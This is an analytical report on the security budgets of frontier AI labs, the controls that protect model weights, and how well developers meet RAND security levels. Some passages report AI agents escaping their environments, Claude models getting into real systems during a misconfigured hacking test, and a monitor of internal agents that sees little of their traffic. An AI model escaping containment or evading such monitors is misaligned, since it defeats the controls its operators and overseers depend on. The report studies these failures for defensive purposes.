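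At ordinary companies, even the head of security earns much less than that. The median total pay of an American CISO was $397,000 in 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *2026 CISO Salary Report*). The budget below therefore uses two levels of pay, $500,000 and $1.2 million.

The IANS survey implies $63 of spending on software, outsourcing, training and everything else for every $37 spent on staff. Applying that ratio to a lab's salaries would overstate those other costs, because software doesn't cost more when engineers earn more. At $200,000 each, 200 security staff would cost $40 million, which implies $68 million of other spending.

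The last item assumes that security takes five minutes of each employee's working day, or about 77,000 hours in total over 230 days. The lower-pay column uses $300 an hour, and the higher-pay column uses $650, which is $1.2 million divided by 1,840 working hours.

| Yearly cost | Lower pay | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two $50 hardware keys each (first year) | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Other tools and services | $68 million | $68 million |
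| 200 security staff | $100 million | $240 million |
| Five minutes a day from everyone | $23 million | $50 million |
| Total | $191 million | $358 million |

Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the 12 months to September. At that rate, a 4,000-person lab would take in $26.4 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.286 billion, so computing and infrastructure took 55% of revenue. At the same share, the hypothetical lab would spend about $14.5 billion a year on them.

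Security then costs a total of 0.7% to 1.4% of revenue, or 1.3% to 2.5% of the computing bill. Without lost time, which the surveys don't include, it costs 0.6% to 1.2% of revenue. This is close to the IANS average, but two to four times the 0.3% that a very large company might spend.

The average share of IT budgets spent on security is a poor guide to what a lab should spend. If the lab's whole computing bill counted as IT, applying the 10.9% average would give a security budget of about $1.6 billion a year. Most of the lab's computers train models or serve customers, and doubling their number doesn't double the work of protecting them.

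Security takes a larger share of revenue at a lab with less revenue per employee. A year earlier, Anthropic took in $1.4 million per employee. At that rate, the same budget would be 3.4% to 6.4% of revenue.

### What moves the total

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the higher-pay case.

| Change | Effect on the yearly total |
|---|---|
| Keys cost $20 instead of $50 | Down $0.24 million |
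| Security takes one minute a day instead of five | Down $40 million |
| Security takes 15 minutes a day | Up $100 million |
| 100 security staff instead of 200 | Down $120 million |
| 400 security staff | Up $240 million |
| Security leaves 1% of computing idle | Up $145 million |

Security keys add little to the total cost, so a lab saves almost nothing by giving them only to senior staff. Staff numbers affect the total much more, and the assumed 5% is the least reliable figure in the budget.

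The cost of idle computers is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in anyone's security budget. Losing 1% of a year's computing is the same as stopping every computer for less than four days. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, though this may have affected only some of its computers. If a similar pause left a fifth of the hypothetical lab's computers idle, it would cost the lab about $87 million. A security team that spends a few million dollars more on testing its controls before switching them on could easily recover the money by avoiding one long outage.

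### Time lost and time saved

The five minutes a day are an assumption, and the research covers only parts of it. Eight logins a day would take 2.2 minutes at the speed of key-and-fingerprint logins in the German trial. That leaves almost three minutes for updates, blocked websites and requests for access.

Employees would spend some of that time even with weaker security. In the same trial, logging in with a password and app code took about five seconds longer than with a security key. If that difference held for eight logins a day, keys would save 4,000 people about 10,400 hours a year, worth $6.8 million at $650 an hour. The keys would cost $0.4 million, and half an hour of enrolment for each person another $1.3 million. The trial was small, so the real saving could be much lower, but even at 30% of the measured saving, the lab would recover these costs within the first year.

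Companies can also drop controls that waste time, such as the annual security course, which showed no benefit in the San Diego phishing trial. An hour-long course for 4,000 people costs $2.6 million at $650 an hour per person. Spending a few minutes on how to report a suspicious message would probably be a better use of their time, unless a contract or regulator requires the full course.

An average of five minutes can also hide who loses the most time. If restrictions take one working day a month from each of 50 key researchers, they add only 4,800 hours a year, about 6% of the total. But those researchers' experiments may determine when the next model is ready, and pricing their time at an hourly rate leaves out the cost of a late release.

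Anthropic and OpenAI have given different accounts of how much their security measures slow research, but neither has published a comparison of its research output before and after adopting them.

### What fast growth adds

Anthropic had 178 employees in 2023, about 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the company's prospectus. Over the last 21 months of that period, its headcount doubled about every eight months. With steady growth at that rate, about two in five employees have been there for less than six months, even if nobody leaves.

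Rapid hiring weakens several controls. Help-desk workers are less likely to recognise the voice of someone who asks for a new key. Monitoring software has little record of a new employee's normal behaviour to compare with, and employees may have to approve requests from colleagues they have never met. New employees need access on their first day, and a hurried manager may copy the permissions of someone who has been there for years. A lab can prepare a standard set of permissions for each job, so that managers have to justify only the additions.

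Security teams also struggle to grow as fast as the companies they protect. Suppose 5% of Anthropic's 940 employees, or 47 people, worked in security at the end of 2024. If the team had grown by 7% a year, the average in IANS's 2025 survey, it would have had about 53 people by September 2026, or 1% of the staff. Keeping the share at 5% would have required 265 people, so the team would have had to add more than ten specialists a month.

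Money can't solve the staff shortage quickly if every company wants the same people. Only 11% of the CISOs in that survey considered their teams adequately staffed, and only 22% of those with teams of 100 or more did. Managers often want larger teams, which explains some of this, but the CISOs also reported that shortages had delayed or cancelled security projects.

Setting the security budget once a year works poorly for a lab growing this fast. Suppose a lab with Anthropic's revenue spent 0.69% of it, about $8 million, on security in the first half of 2025. A 14% increase a year later, the average for venture-backed companies in 2026, would bring that to about $9 million. But revenue had grown fourteen-fold, so security's share would have fallen to less than 0.06%. A lab can avoid this by tying the budget to headcount and the number of sites that hold weights, and reviewing it every quarter.

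Each new arrangement with a computing provider gives the security team another set of administrators, network controls and logs to deal with. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports seven infrastructure contracts worth a total of $630 billion, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic has also begun buying its own chips for some dedicated data centres that other companies operate. Of the $630 billion, 70% is in contracts that can't be cancelled, and Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab in that position should agree on security terms before signing, because afterwards it can't threaten to leave, and a site that fails its security review still costs money while it stands idle.

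New offices need locks, cameras, reception staff and separate guest networks, but a lab can use the same design in each one. Old systems are harder to manage. When a team moves to a new data store, the old one often stays on because a forgotten job still uses it, and the engineer who understood it may have changed teams. If a lab starts 20 internal systems a month and retires five, it has 315 more after 21 months, and each needs patches and an owner. The team that launches a replacement should have to set a date for switching off the old system.

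The amount of code also outgrows what people can review carefully. 梁 says that AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code and that the company's average engineer produced more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A lab can automate the routine checks and keep the code that can reach the weights small enough for two people to review every change properly.

### Building early or adding later

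The cost of adding a control later depends on how many systems the lab has built without it. In the earlier example, replacing 500 permanent keys took 3,250 hours and cost $2.1 million at $650 an hour. Suppose a lab of 940 people has 500 of these keys and doesn't replace them until it has 5,300 employees. If the number of keys grows at the same rate as the staff, the lab will then have about 2,800 keys, and replacing them will take about 18,300 hours and cost $11.9 million.

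Waiting can avoid wasted work, because a young company may discard its first systems along with anything it did to secure them. In this example, though, waiting would reduce the expected work only if the early work had more than an 80% chance of being wasted, even ignoring the risk of a theft in the meantime. The calculation leaves out the small ongoing effort of following the new rule and the value of the engineers' time, which may be greatest when the company is small and short of money.

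The controls to build early are those every later system will inherit, such as central login, short-lived credentials, a single place for the weights and a list of permitted network destinations. Round-the-clock monitoring and formal research compartments can wait until the company has more systems to monitor and more research to separate. A company of 178 people could not sensibly assign 55 of them to monitoring, but it could require a hardware key for every login and pay an outside firm to monitor its systems.

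OpenAI's repairs in 2026 show how disruptive late changes can be, but starting sooner would not have avoided all of the repairs. Early designers might not have anticipated AI agents that could attack other companies' systems.

### Why a lab might still spend too little

If security costs only about 1% of revenue, a lab can afford it, but may still underinvest because delaying a model release is expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and 梁 reports that more than 80% of it came from models released in the six months to September 2026. Those models therefore earned at least $146 million a day. If a security review delayed such models by a week and a tenth of that week's revenue went to competitors, the lab would lose about $100 million, as much as 200 security staff would cost at the lower pay.

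Rivals face the same choice, so no lab wants to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but wants most other measures to slow AI development to apply to the whole industry. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports a related warning from the prospectus that the company's models could develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures.

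A lab also doesn't pay for all the damage a theft would cause. From a purely commercial point of view, a control is worth buying if

*d* × *L* > *c*

where *d* is the reduction in the yearly chance of theft, *L* is the lab's own loss from a theft and *c* is the yearly cost of the control. For society as a whole, the test is

*d* × (*L* + *E*) > *c*

where *E* is the harm to everyone else. Suppose a control costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the lab $500 million and outsiders $5 billion, the control is worth $25 million a year to the lab and $275 million to society. A lab that considers only its own losses would turn it down.

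Insurance can correct this kind of problem by charging careless companies more, but only for losses an insurer can cover. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that, according to the prospectus, "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Premiums may therefore not reflect the largest losses.

The opposing argument is that *L* is already large enough. Coinbase expected to lose up to $400 million because criminals had bribed a few of its support agents. Listed AI companies could lose far more. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, investors expected the company to be worth at least $1.8 trillion, so a 1% fall would cost shareholders $18 billion. If a theft of the weights caused such a fall, the control in the example would be worth about $900 million a year to shareholders, 18 times its cost.

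Investors might not react that way. An undetected theft would not affect the share price, and even a detected one might have little effect because models have a short commercial life. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, the theft of last year's model costs the lab little, but that model could help criminals for years. The gap between the lab's loss and everyone else's is therefore probably widest for older models, which a lab may be tempted to guard less carefully because they no longer earn much.

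Breaches at other companies don't seem to do much to increase security spending. Hinton reports that among CISOs whose budgets grew in 2026, 48% gave higher business or operational risk as a reason, but only 3% cited a major breach in their industry. OpenAI made its most expensive changes after incidents in its own systems.

A lab can give itself a stronger incentive to invest in security by making security a condition of releasing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Under such a rule, neglecting security delays the release, so the pressure to release quickly becomes a reason to hire security engineers. But the company writes the rule and can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Rules that outsiders enforce on every lab would be harder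 to relax, and no lab would lose customers to a rival that neglected security.

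## AI developers' practices measured against this standard

Outsiders know much more about what AI developers promise on security than about what they do. Anthropic has published enough for its security to be compared with RAND's security levels in some detail. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less, and the other large developers very little. Judging by what it has published, Anthropic has a credible defence against outside criminals but has not shown that it meets SL3. It also says openly that its defences do not cover the employees who could do the most damage.

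### What each kind of evidence can show

A promise is the weakest evidence because it only states an intention. It is still useful if it names the attackers a company plans to stop, because outsiders can then notice when the company lowers its target. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach danger limits.

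A company's description of the controls it already has is stronger evidence, because a false description could bring lawsuits and many employees would recognize it as false. But companies rarely say how much of their operations these descriptions cover. A company that says two people approve access to its model weights may enforce this for its main store but not for copies on a forgotten research cluster.

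A certificate means an outsider has checked whether a company follows its own procedures. Anthropic listed four in 2025: SOC 2, the international standards ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 42001 (management of AI), and CSA STAR Level 2, a scheme for cloud services. None of them corresponds to a particular level of attacker ability, so nobody can convert them into a RAND level.

Outside tests give more direct evidence of whether controls would stop an attacker because the testers try to break in. But a failed attempt shows only that their methods didn't work in the time they had, and companies seldom publish the results. Anthropic said that outside audits of its first design for ASL-3, its security standard for more capable models, produced important suggestions, but it did not say what they were.

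Incidents are the best evidence that a control failed, but they are poor evidence that one works. Judging developers by their incidents also makes those that disclose more look worse. Much of what is known about the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's own risk report, and a developer that publishes no such report will appear to have had fewer incidents.

### Anthropic's standard and its ten controls

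Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed the extra protection, though it hadn't established that it did. Under the standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately.

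The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls to meet the standard, including decoy systems that reveal intruders who access them. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. That figure predates most of the company's growth.

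Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls. The August edition lists the same ten, according to ai.rud.is. The gaps in the right-hand column below follow from how each control works and are not Anthropic's own caveats.

| Control | What it mainly stops | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Copying the weights within hours | Compressed copies and overlooked exits |
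| A second person's approval for access to weights | An intruder with one hijacked account | Colluding staff, automated jobs |
| Only approved programs on staff devices | Most infostealers | Harmful commands run through approved tools |
| Hardware keys | Fake login pages | Session tokens stolen after login |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | Stolen logins used on other machines | An infected company laptop |
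| No writing of weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Copying to an intruder's cloud account | Theft from a machine's memory |
| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Tokens sold days after the theft | Malware still on the device |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | Moving from a sales system to the weights | Accounts that work on both sides |
| Central logs and automatic alerts | Unusual copying or access | Activity that nobody logs |
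| Sensitive requests only from approved network locations | Stolen credentials used from elsewhere | An intruder already inside the network |

The controls reinforce one another. A criminal who buys an engineer's session token has to use it within the hour, from an approved device and network, then persuade a colleague to approve access, and then copy terabytes slowly enough to avoid setting off an alert. If all ten controls work everywhere, they are a strong defence against commodity attackers and most mid-tier outside groups.

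Outsiders can't tell whether the controls work everywhere. The August report has caveats on six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted them and did not say which six they concern. In February, and in its separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld details of only one control, two-party approval. The increase could mean that the controls got worse, that Anthropic found more gaps, or that it documented them more thoroughly.

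A redacted caveat might be harmless, such as an exemption for one old test system, or serious, such as a bandwidth limit that doesn't apply at one cloud provider. Anthropic has a good reason to hide either from attackers, but outsiders can't give it full credit for any of the ten until somebody independent reads the full text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an external review and had not done so.

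The August report does include one outside test, of the system that checks what Anthropic's AI agents do on its internal network. A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. None were as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. According to ai.rud.is, the system checks only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. The system is meant to detect misbehaving AI models rather than human thieves, but an intruder could try to take over an agent that already has access. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview occasionally received "relatively sensitive internal access", which increased the risk of exposing data.

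A supplier's mistake also left a network limit missing without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards for a hacking test, got into real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because the outside company that owned the test environment had misconfigured it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI. No weights were involved, but a site that holds weights could lack an egress limit in the same way.

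In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's security for its model weights was still at ASL-3, and the company said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-day attacks.

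It also expects the job to get harder. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and AI models improve attackers' abilities faster than companies improve their defences. Attackers have more reason to steal a model as Anthropic blocks other ways to get an unrestricted one, for example by checking customers' identities and making it harder to train a copy on Claude's answers.

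### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams caused an argument late in 2025, when Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in hosting Claude. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company couldn't keep this promise against its own hosts. (The RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the ASL-3 standard.) The argument has four steps:

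1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at cloud providers.
2. The providers run Claude in many ordinary data centres, so copies of the weights are on their machines.
3. With a senior executive's support, a provider's team could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines, for example by altering the access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, because it is very hard to stop someone who controls a machine from reading its memory.

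Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, but did not consider the hosting arrangement especially reckless. The complaint was that a company should follow its written commitments as worded.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections wherever it runs its models and has made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He later pointed to a 14 May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard.

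Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer, and cited a CISA definition that seemed to support this. He doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. He was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups.

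Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers, and the footnote defining insider risk is attached to those words. Habryka estimates that counting everyone at the providers with access to the machines would also expand the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000.

Karnofsky answered that he had meant only people authorised to access the weights themselves, most of whom work at Anthropic. That makes the exclusion much smaller but brings back the original problem. A data-centre manager who can reach the machine but isn't authorised to read the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider, so the promise covers an attack by that person. Karnofsky guessed that such people would struggle to take the weights, but said he wasn't confident.

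Neither side published evidence on whether a provider could carry out such a theft. Anthropic's 2025 standard required hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, approval for access and protection against their own insiders. These should help against a rogue technician, but would help much less if the provider's executives ordered the theft, because the provider operates the controls.

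Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. That low chance is reassuring about the safety of the weights, but Anthropic promised to withstand an attempt, and the likelihood of one doesn't show whether it kept that promise.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but the definition in the February 2026 report still leaves unclear whether a provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic could settle this dispute with one sentence stating whether the standard covers theft by the companies that host its models. According to the February report, Anthropic dropped the lists of required controls in its earlier policies because they were too rigid. The change gives its engineers more room to adopt better controls, but leaves outsiders with fewer specific promises to check.

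### What the other developers have committed to

The Future of Life Institute summarises each developer's published safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will handle severe risks. The grades below come from the Index's "Safety Frameworks" category.

| Developer | Grade | Commitment on security, as the Index summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
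| OpenAI | C+ | Security controls once a model reaches "High" capability |
| Google DeepMind | C | RAND levels from SL2+ to SL4, depending on capability |
| Meta | C− | None mentioned |
| xAI | D | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− | No framework; signed a Chinese industry commitment |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework; signed the same commitment |
| Mistral | F | No framework; signed an international commitment |

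OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its own protections remain stronger than theirs. That condition limits a race to the bottom, but outsiders would struggle to verify it because developers publish so little about their security.

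OpenAI has described real controls on access and outgoing traffic too, but Hacktron's intrusion and the two escapes by OpenAI's own agents show how far actual security can fall short of such descriptions. OpenAI then published unusually specific accounts of its repairs, including response times that outsiders can hold it to. They are good evidence that its security is improving, but they don't show which RAND level it has reached.

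Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most clearly. Its April 2026 framework recommends "SL2+", presumably SL2 or somewhat better, for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

Those targets are lower than they may seem. For a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon, Google DeepMind recommends a level just above the one meant to stop lone hackers. It also adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the specific measures in the benchmarks, so it could claim SL3 without, for example, an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

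Google may do more than its framework recommends, since it uses hardware keys company-wide. But the framework sets target security levels, so it doesn't show which controls protect the model weights today.

The mitigations the Index lists for Meta, such as refusals, rate limits and identity checks, mostly concern how the model is used. Those listed for xAI are safety training, system prompts and filters. These are summaries, so the full documents may include more about theft.

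DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed a commitment from a Chinese government research institute. It covers encrypting operational data, enforcing access controls, and monitoring and protecting the software and hardware that run their AI systems. Mistral has signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which mention "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Neither text specifies what kind of attacker the controls should stop or sets a minimum level of security.

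Several of these companies publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, so their weight security matters mainly for models they haven't released. Mistral also installs models on customers' own computers, including for Singapore's armed forces, so the security of those copies depends partly on the customer.

### Ratings measure documents

A company's grade in the Index is weak evidence of whether a criminal could steal its weights. Seven experts assigned the grades using public documents and survey answers from five of the nine companies. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that what companies officially report is true.

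The category for safety frameworks, which uses criteria from the non-profit SaferAI, comes closest to assessing security. It considers what a company has written about controlling access to its models. A developer with poor security could do well by publishing a thorough framework, and any developer without a published framework would fail, even if its security were excellent. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has its own security team and sells computing to other companies, but gets a D−. Its actual security could be much better or much worse than that of Meta, which gets a C−.

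The grades are still useful for judging whether a company has made any commitments it can be held to, but they are a poor basis for choosing the developer with the most secure weights.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. They must state which attackers their security is meant to stop and adopt measures that meet that goal. The measures must protect unreleased weights and the interfaces used to access them, address insider threats, and include checks that the security works. A signatory whose standard excludes attacks by the staff with the most access, as ASL-3 does, would still need some defence against them.

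California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it secures unreleased model weights against people inside and outside the company. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 require similar frameworks.

The California law turns a company's published promise into a legal duty, which makes the promise better evidence than it used to be. But the law doesn't set a RAND level, a patch deadline or a limit on how many people can read the weights. A cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to obey.

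### The evidence control by control

The next table combines the published descriptions with the incidents from earlier sections. "Reported" means the company says it has the control. "Contradicted" means an incident showed the control missing or failing in at least one place, and "unknown" means the public evidence is inconclusive.

| Developer | Hardware-key login | Control of access to weights | Limits on outgoing data | Separation of sensitive systems | Control of vendors |
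|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported; tested from outside | Contradicted |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Reported | Reported; contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Google DeepMind | Reported for all Google staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Contradicted (2023 leak) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | Contradicted (2024 leak) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
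| xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Cathedral's intrusion was an outside test of Anthropic's separation, and it reached business systems but apparently not the weights. Because this was one attempt by one small company, the "tested" entry doesn't mean that the separation has been proved to work. The contradiction on vendors refers to the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview. For OpenAI, the entries refer to its escaped agents, Hacktron's route from the forum to the code, and the customer data that Mixpanel lost.

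The leaks at Meta and Mistral are old, and both companies may have changed their practices since. Wiz's survey of leaked keys can't fill the empty cells because it named very few of the companies it found. An "unknown" rating is no better than a "contradicted" one. xAI's row has no failures because so little is known about its controls, while Anthropic and OpenAI have attracted more outside attackers and more has been disclosed about them.

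### Whether leading developers are at SL3

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. They overlap on outside attackers, since both are meant to stop crime syndicates and industrial spies.

SL3 and ASL-3 differ most in how they treat insiders. SL3 covers threats from a company's own staff, whereas ASL-3 excludes the staff with the most access. A developer could therefore fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

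The way Anthropic serves customers also fits poorly with SL3, which calls for keeping weights in a few central stores on unshared machines. Habryka infers from the list of cloud regions offering Claude that the weights are in a large number of data centres. Dedicated machines could solve the sharing problem, but they wouldn't reduce the number of sites.

Other requirements are undocumented. Anthropic's ten controls don't include an interface that makes weights hard to copy or a cap on the number of people with access. They also don't include patch deadlines, which even SL1 requires. SL2 requires vendor reviews, and Anthropic's February assessment left out the human-feedback platforms, which raises doubts about how complete its reviews are.

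The claim of being "broadly at SL3" is plausible for Anthropic if it means that an ordinary crime syndicate would probably fail to steal the weights of the main models. It may also be true of Google, given its long experience, but that is a guess from reputation. OpenAI is harder to judge because its most serious failures led to code and the internet rather than to the weights, and it has since rebuilt much of the affected system. There isn't enough evidence to assign any level to the remaining developers.

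The evidence doesn't support the claim that any leading developer meets RAND's benchmark for SL3. An outside team with access to the unredacted documents and permission to attack could learn more about a developer's security in a few months than can be learned from all the frameworks and ratings. The team would need to test the security of model weights stored with cloud providers and try to recruit or impersonate an insider, as well as attack the login page.

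### The record on stolen weights

The strongest argument that current security is adequate is that nobody has confirmed a theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found none up to December 2025. Intruders reached models, business records or code at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but the companies reported no sign that anyone had taken weights.

A company's statement that it found no sign of theft is only as reliable as its logs, and Anthropic had no monitoring record of the agents that deleted jobs on its sensitive cluster. A company that does detect a theft may withhold the news to protect its reputation or an investigation.

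The silence tells us more about some thieves than others, as an invented example shows. Suppose there was a 30% chance that somebody had stolen a frontier model's weights by now. If the thief was a state, perhaps 10% of such thefts would have become public. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability only from 30% to about 28%:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

Perhaps 80% of thefts by criminal groups that sell or post what they steal would have become public, so the lack of reports lowers the probability of such a theft to about 8%. This is moderately good evidence that criminals haven't been selling frontier weights widely. It is weak evidence that the controls work, because the most capable groups may not have tried to steal weights, especially while they can use the models cheaply through stolen accounts.
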